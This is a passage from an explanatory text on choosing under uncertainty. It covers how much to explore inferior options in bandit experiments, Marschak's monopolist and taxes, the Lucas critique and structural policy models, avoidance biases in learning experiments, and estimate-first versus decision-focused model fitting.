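A chooser who knows how accurate an estimate has to be can calculate how many trials it needs. An estimate with standard error $s$ needs $\sigma^2/s^2$ trials, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the option's payoffs. For options that succeed or fail, the variance is at most 0.25, so the chooser can calculate a sufficient number before the first trial. A standard error of 0.02, for example, needs at most 625 trials. Trying B that many times would lose about 62 successes, but a good low-regret rule would make about 450 of those trials anyway over 10,000 rounds. The extra accuracy therefore means only about 17 fewer successes.

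Without a target for accuracy, the chooser has to decide how much payoff to give up for a better estimate. The combined score for payoff and accuracy from Erraqabi and colleagues, described earlier, multiplies the errors by the square root of the number of rounds. For a given weight, the ideal share of trials for each option therefore does not depend on the length of the experiment. With a weight of 0.9 on payoff, B gets 24 per cent of the trials even if there are a million rounds. This is hard to justify if the chooser cares about the actual size of the errors, which would be tiny after that many rounds.

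Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, leave out this scaling. They minimise $\lambda$ times the sum of the typical errors plus $1-\lambda$ times the average regret per round. In a long experiment of $N$ rounds, the ideal number of trials for an inferior option with standard deviation $\sigma$ and gap $\Delta$ is approximately

$$\left(\frac{\lambda\,\sigma}{2(1-\lambda)\,\Delta}\right)^{2/3} N^{2/3}.$$

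With equal weights, this gives B about 850 of 10,000 trials, or 18,400 of a million. B's share falls from 8.5 to 1.8 per cent, but 18,400 is still far more than the 680 or so trials that a low-regret rule would give B in a million rounds. At the ideal number of trials, the weighted regret per round from an inferior option is half its weighted error. In the shorter experiment, B's standard error is 0.017 and the regret is 0.0085 per round. A chooser who thinks this is too much regret for such an estimate should lower $\lambda$.

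The formula requires the gap and the standard deviation, which the chooser doesn't know at the start. In the simplest of Lin and colleagues' three methods, the chooser explores in round $t$ with probability $c\,t^{-1/3}$, picking an option according to fixed probabilities. Otherwise, it follows an ordinary low-regret rule. With $c = 1$, this reserves about 700 of 10,000 rounds for exploration. If the chooser picks evenly between A and B in these rounds, it needs a $c$ of about 1.8 to get 625 reserved trials of B.

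If the chooser marks the reserved rounds in the record, each option's unweighted average payoff in those rounds is unbiased, because earlier payoffs did not affect which option the chooser took. The reserved rounds also keep every option's probability of being chosen high enough for stabilised weights, so an analyst can use the rest of the record too.

A fixed schedule can suit a problem poorly. Lin and colleagues simulated eight options for 1,000 rounds, with equal weights on error and regret. The combined loss was 1.38 with the ideal shares and 1.42 with a version of Erraqabi and colleagues' method. The fixed schedule's loss was 1.78, about the same as the 1.77 from dividing all the trials evenly. A second method, which uses estimates of the gaps and standard deviations to adjust the amount of exploration, reduced the loss to 1.58. In an easier problem with six options and a clear winner,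 the fixed schedule did better than the adjusted one.

The chooser can usually divide the reserved trials evenly among the options. Lin and colleagues calculate the gain from first estimating each option's standard deviation in a pilot and then giving more trials to the more variable options. With standard deviations of 3, 3, 3 and 4, this method reduces total squared error by less than 2 per cent at best, and it needs a pilot of 260 trials to beat an even division. With standard deviations of 1, 1, 1 and 5, it can reduce the error by up to 43 per cent, and a pilot of 12 trials is enough.

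## Choosing again when options, costs or goals change

Accurate estimates of inferior options' payoffs don't increase what the chooser earns while the best option stays the same and the chooser keeps taking it. They become useful when conditions change and the chooser has to decide again. Knowing only which of ten options is best doesn't show which to choose if that one becomes unavailable. A chooser who knows the average payoffs of all ten can identify the best option in any of the 1,013 groups of two or more that might remain available, even after a known change in costs.

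Suppose the owner of a food stall can trade at the station, the market or the park. The owner has been at the station for years and knows the profit there, but is wrong about which of the other two is more profitable.

| | Station | Market | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average daily profit | £100 | £80 | £60 |
| Owner's estimate | £100 | £50 | £65 |

The errors do no harm while nothing changes. But if the station closes, the owner moves to the park and earns £60 a day, when the market would pay £80. Experience at the park lowers the owner's estimate for it to £60, which is still above the £50 estimate for the market, so a greedy owner never tries the market and misses out on £20 every day.

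Now suppose the station stays open but starts charging for the pitch. The market becomes the best choice once the fee passes £20. With a fee of £30, the station yields £70 and the owner expects at most £65 elsewhere, so the owner stays and makes £10 a day less than at the market. With a fee of £50, the owner moves to the park and makes £20 a day less than at the market.

Ranking the other two pitches correctly would solve only the first problem. An owner with estimates of £100, £65 and £60 would move to the market if the station closed, but would still pay the £30 fee to stay at the station if it remained open. The chooser needs only the order of the remaining options when one disappears, but also needs to know how far apart the payoffs are when a cost changes.

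A false model that leads to the best choice can also fail after a change. The seller who fits a straight line to exponential demand, described earlier, reaches the best price of £10 when units cost nothing. If each unit starts to cost £10, the seller who relies on the same line will charge £15 and earn £112 a round, while the new best price of £20 would earn £135. A seller who can refit the line at each new price will move to £17.50, then £18.75, and soon earn almost as much as at £20, but one who has to print a catalogue for the whole year will be stuck at £15.

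### Marschak's monopolist

The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that what a decision-maker needs to know depends on which changes they expect. His example was a monopolist who chooses how much to produce and may face a tax.

Suppose a firm can sell $q$ units a day at a price of $20 - q/5$ pounds each, and each unit costs £4 to make. Its daily profit is $(16 - q/5)\,q$, which peaks at £320 when it makes 40 units.

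| Expected change | New best output | What the firm needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | the best output |
| A fixed daily tax, or a percentage of profit | 40 | the best output, and whether staying open is still worthwhile |
| A tax of £4 per unit | 30 | how profit varies with output |
| A tax of half of all sales revenue | 30 | how revenue and costs each vary with output |

The University of Toronto's *Examples and exercises on a profit-maximizing monopolist that sets a single price* covers both taxes in the second row. Like the forgotten rent and the change of currency in the earlier shop example, these taxes don't change the best choice, unless a fixed tax is large enough to make the firm close.

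The tax per unit subtracts $4q$ from the old profit, so a firm that knows its old profit curve can calculate the new one without knowing how much of the profit comes from high prices and how much from low costs. If the firm stayed at 40 units, it would earn £160 instead of the £180 it could earn by changing its output.

The old profit curve isn't enough to find the best output under the tax on revenue. A second firm with no production costs that sells at a price of $16 - q/5$ has the same profit as the first at every output. Yet when the tax takes half of revenue, the second firm should still make 40 units, while the first should cut its output to 30. A firm can't work out which of these positions it is in from past profits alone, however much data it has.

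A government that wants to raise as much money as possible by taxing the first firm has to know how the firm's output responds to the tax, but it doesn't have to know the firm's profit. Under a tax of $t$ pounds per unit, the firm makes $40 - 2.5t$ units, so the tax raises $t(40 - 2.5t)$ pounds. This peaks at £160 when the tax is £8 per unit.

The government might already have this knowledge if it has tried several tax rates. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, says that evaluating a policy that has been used before is "just a table look-up exercise" if the analyst can adjust for other changes. For a tax that nobody has tried, Marschak used structural equations, which describe how buyers and sellers behave and still hold after the policy changes.

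Such equations help only if something in the past resembles the new policy. A sales tax raises the price buyers pay, so their reactions to earlier price rises show how they would react to the tax. Heckman notes that the earlier prices must also cover the range the tax would produce, unless the analyst assumes a shape for the demand curve. Marschak assumed straight lines, so a few points were enough to determine the whole line. If a government started setting taxes at random and people had never faced such uncertainty, past price changes wouldn't show how they would respond.

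Knowing the whole structure is often unnecessary. In *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, Heckman (2010) uses "Marschak's Maxim" for the advice to answer a well-defined question with as few assumptions as possible. Many policy questions depend only on combinations of structural parameters, which can be easier to estimate than the parameters themselves. In the example of the tax per unit, a firm that already knows its best output needs only one more number, the curvature of its profit curve, to work out how far to cut production.

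### Predicting the effects of an untried policy

People may change their behaviour when a policy changes, which makes old data a poor guide. Suppose a shop holds sales on unpredictable days and finds that a sale triples the number of customers. If it announces a sale every Friday, many customers will wait for Friday, and the old figures will overstate the gain. Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the Lucas critique, about economic forecasting in 1976.

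*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) applies the critique to machine learning. DSGE models are mathematical models of whole economies. They separate "deep" parameters, such as people's preferences and technology, from the rule that the government or central bank follows. If the deep parameters stay the same when the rule changes, an economist can solve the model again under the new rule. A learner that has only fitted outcomes under the old rule makes biased predictions under the new one, and more data from the old rule won't remove the bias.

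Economists disagree about how often anyone can find parameters that really stay the same. In his 2013 book *The Limits of Inference without Theory*, Kenneth Wolpin argues that researchers who avoid explicit models of behaviour give up much of their ability to predict the effects of new policies. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, largely agrees but thinks Wolpin says too little about what can go wrong with such models:

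- There may be no parameters that are truly unaffected by policy.
- Working out what a detailed theory implies can take an impossible amount of computation.
- Several theories may fit the same data, and only further assumptions can decide between them.
- A theory may allow many different equilibria and so predict very little.

One of the best tests of a structural model comes from Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid families whose children attended school. In 2006, Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of schooling and fertility using only the control group, which received no payments. They then predicted how the payments would affect the families who received them, and Rust judges those predictions reasonably accurate. The model could predict the effect of a subsidy absent from its data because a subsidy changes the cost of attending school, much as Marschak's tax changes a price.

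Rust also cites a 1992 study in which structural models predicted workers' responses to a temporary retirement offer much better than models without a theory of behaviour did. But he concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether structural models have made policy forecasts more reliable overall, because there are few clear cases in which they have improved actual policy. Heckman's 1999 paper found few structural parameters that stayed stable in economic data.

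A model can also have the right form and still make uncertain predictions. Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues (2021), in *Structural models for policy-making*, re-examined an influential 1997 model of how young people choose between school and work. They found considerable uncertainty in its policy predictions once they allowed for errors in the estimated parameters. Analysts usually ignore these errors, an approach called certainty equivalence. The paper instead compares policies across a set of plausible parameter values.

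Randomised trials estimate a policy's average effect with few assumptions, which is why critics of structural models prefer them. But trials are expensive and most test a single design, as Todd and Wolpin (2023) point out in *The Best of Both Worlds*. A trial of one subsidy usually can't show what would happen if the subsidy were twice as large. Todd and Wolpin recommend using the trial to check a model, as in the Progresa study. Random assignment makes the trial's two groups alike, so if a model fitted to one group predicts the other badly, the model is wrong. If the model passes, researchers can use it to compare designs that the trial didn't include. The test gives less support to predictions about designs further from the one tested, so correctly predicting the effect of a school subsidy is better evidence that the model will be right about a larger subsidy than about building new schools.

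### Options that people avoid

People often lack accurate estimates when they have to choose again. Fazio, Eiser and Shook showed this in 2004 with a computer game called BeanFest. Players see beans that differ in shape and number of speckles, and decide whether to eat each one. A good bean adds 10 points of energy and a bad one takes away 10, but players find out which kind it is only by eating it.

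When later asked which beans were good, players recognised bad beans more reliably than good ones. As under the greedy rule, they tried the beans they overrated and discovered the error, but avoided the ones they underrated and so never found out. When a version of the game showed players every bean's value whether or not they ate it, they recognised good and bad beans about equally well. This is evidence that the errors come from avoidance rather than from a better memory for bad experiences.

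Denrell and March described the same mechanism in 2001 as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked and avoid what has failed become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk.

Suppose a safe option always pays 0, and a risky one pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each chooser keeps taking the risky option until its average payoff falls below 0. Half give up after the first trial, and about three quarters give up within ten trials. Everyone eventually gives up with a negative estimate of the risky option, even though its true average is 0.

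So far this makes no difference to the average payoff, which is the same for both options. But if the safe option's payoff drops to −0.5, everyone should go back to the risky one. The half who gave up on the risky option after one trial still rate it at −1, so they stay with the safe option and lose 0.5 per round.

### Options that people meet in new combinations

Even people who have tried every option may not have learned payoffs they can compare. In a 2017 study, Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham trained people on pairs of options, then suddenly offered the options in new combinations. Their choices matched those of a learner who knew how good each option was relative to its old partner, but not how much it paid. Brain signals recorded during the task also matched this relative learning.

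Bavard and colleagues ran a similar test with 60 people in 2018. In one pair of symbols, the better symbol paid €1 with probability 0.75 and the worse one with probability 0.25. Another pair had the same probabilities but a prize of only 10 cents. Two more pairs involved losses of the same sizes. Participants learned to choose well within the pairs, and then had to choose between symbols from different pairs.

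| Symbol | Average payoff | Value relative to the pair's largest prize |
|---|---|---|
| Better, €1 pair | 75 cents | 0.75 |
| Worse, €1 pair | 25 cents | 0.25 |
| Better, 10-cent pair | 7.5 cents | 0.75 |
| Worse, 10-cent pair | 2.5 cents | 0.25 |

People tended to prefer the better symbol from the 10-cent pair to the worse symbol from the €1 pair, even though the first paid less than a third as much. Rescaling each payoff by the largest prize in its pair explains this preference. It makes the difference between symbols 0.5 in both pairs (last column), so the 5-cent difference is as easy to learn as the 50-cent one. This helps while the pairs stay together, but it removes the information needed to compare symbols across pairs.

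Later studies have supported the finding. In 2021, Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri tested 800 people in eight versions of the task and found that making the first stage easier led to more mistakes with the new combinations. Good performance in training therefore doesn't show that someone will choose well after a change. In 2024, Anlló and colleagues found the same dependence on the original pairs among 561 people in 11 countries.

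Researchers still disagree about the cause. Molinaro and Collins argued in 2023 that people find getting the better available outcome rewarding in itself, rather than rescaling payoffs to fit a range. On either account, what people learn helps with the original choice but misleads them in the new one. The gradient bandit has the same limitation. If it learns about two pairs of options separately, the better option in each pair can reach a preference of 2.3, even if one of these two options has ten times the payoff of the other.

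### Fitting the payoffs first or fitting for the decision

A decision-maker with a model can fit it in two ways. One is to estimate first, as under certainty equivalence, by finding the best-fitting parameters and then choosing the best action according to them. The other is to fit for the decision, by looking for the parameters whose recommended action would have done best on the past data. A third approach uses no model and picks the action that would have done best on that data.

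Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compared all three approaches in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. If the model can represent the truth and there is plenty of data, estimating first does best, fitting for the decision comes second and doing without a model comes last. For any size of loss, a higher-ranked approach is no more likely to exceed it than a lower-ranked one. If the model can't represent the truth, the order is reversed.

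With a correct model, the loss under all three approaches shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ observations, so the losses differ only by a constant factor. Near the best action, the loss depends on the squared errors in the parameters. Maximum-likelihood estimation makes those errors as small as possible in large samples, while fitting for the decision uses only part of the information in the data. But when the model is wrong, more data won't help if the best fit leads to the wrong action, as in the earlier example with two routes. Elmachtoub and colleagues confirmed the ranking in simulated stock-ordering and investment problems.

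Suppose a newspaper kiosk loses £9 for each customer it turns away and £1 for each unsold paper, so it should stock enough to meet demand on 90 per cent of days. Daily demand follows a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the kiosk has recorded demand for 100 days. If it fits a normal curve to the record and stocks the curve's 90th percentile, it loses on average about 32p a day more than it would with the best stock. If it instead picks the stock that would have done best on the record, it loses about 51p a day more. Fitting the curve to minimise losses on the record gives the same stock as this second method, because the kiosk has only one quantity to choose.

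Now suppose the kiosk is next to a stadium. Demand is about 100 on four days out of five and about 200 on match days, with a standard deviation of 10 in each case. If the kiosk uses the best-fitting normal curve, it stocks 173 papers, however long the record, and runs out on nearly every match day. The best stock is 200, which costs £19 a day less than stocking 173. Fitting for the decision gets close to 200 after 100 days. In this example, using the wrong model costs about a hundred times as much as using the right one less efficiently.

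A model fitted for one decision can be worse for the next than a model fitted in the ordinary way. Suppose the kiosk raises the mean of its normal curve to 147 so that the curve gives the right stock of 200. The publisher then changes its terms, and an unsold paper now costs as much as a missed sale. The kiosk should now stock enough to meet demand on half of all days, which is about 103 papers. The curve fitted for the old decision gives 147, while the ordinary fit gives 120. If the kiosk has kept its daily records, it can avoid both errors by fitting the curve again for the new decision.

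### Choosing what to learn before a change

Learning every payoff in advance is expensive, because it means trying inferior options many times, and even more so in problems with many steps. A chooser can usually prepare for particular changes at a much lower cost:

1. List the changes that are reasonably likely, such as the loss of an option, a new cost or a different goal.
2. For each change, work out which actions could turn out to be best, given what is still unknown. If only one could, there is nothing to learn for that change.
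3. If several could, find the estimates that would decide between them. These might be the order of two options, the size of a gap, or separate figures for revenue and costs.
4. Compare the cost of learning these now with the cost of waiting until the change happens.

The obvious risk for the owner of the food stall is that the station closes, and the owner would then need to know only whether the market or the park is better. Suppose the owner knows that one of them averages £80 a day in profit and the other £60, but not which, and that daily profits have a standard deviation of £30. Spending nine days at each would earn £540 less than staying at the station, and would give the owner a 92 per cent chance of identifying the better pitch.

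Whether testing in advance is worthwhile depends on how easily the owner could correct a mistake later. If the station closes and the owner has to book another pitch for 300 days, guessing blindly loses £3,000 on average, while choosing based on the test loses about £470. The test is then worthwhile if the chance of closure is above 21 per cent. If the owner can change pitches freely, it is better to wait and test after the closure. Nine days at each pitch would then cost only £180, because the owner is no longer giving up £100 a day at the station. Even if the owner then stays at the pitch that did better for the rest of the 300 days, the average total loss is about £620. Testing in advance would lose about £1,010 in total, so it isn't worthwhile even if the closure is certain.

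A new fee at the station is different, because the owner could stay there, pay the fee and never notice that the market has become better. To prepare for it, the owner needs to know only whether the gap between the station and the best alternative is larger than the fee. If the fee could be up to £15, the station would still be best, because the gap is at least £20. If the fee could reach £30, trying each of the other pitches for a few days would cost less after the fee starts than it would now, because the owner would be giving up less income from the station.

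Some useful knowledge takes almost no effort to collect. For example, Marschak's monopolist can prepare for a tax on revenue by recording its sales and costs separately, without changing its output.
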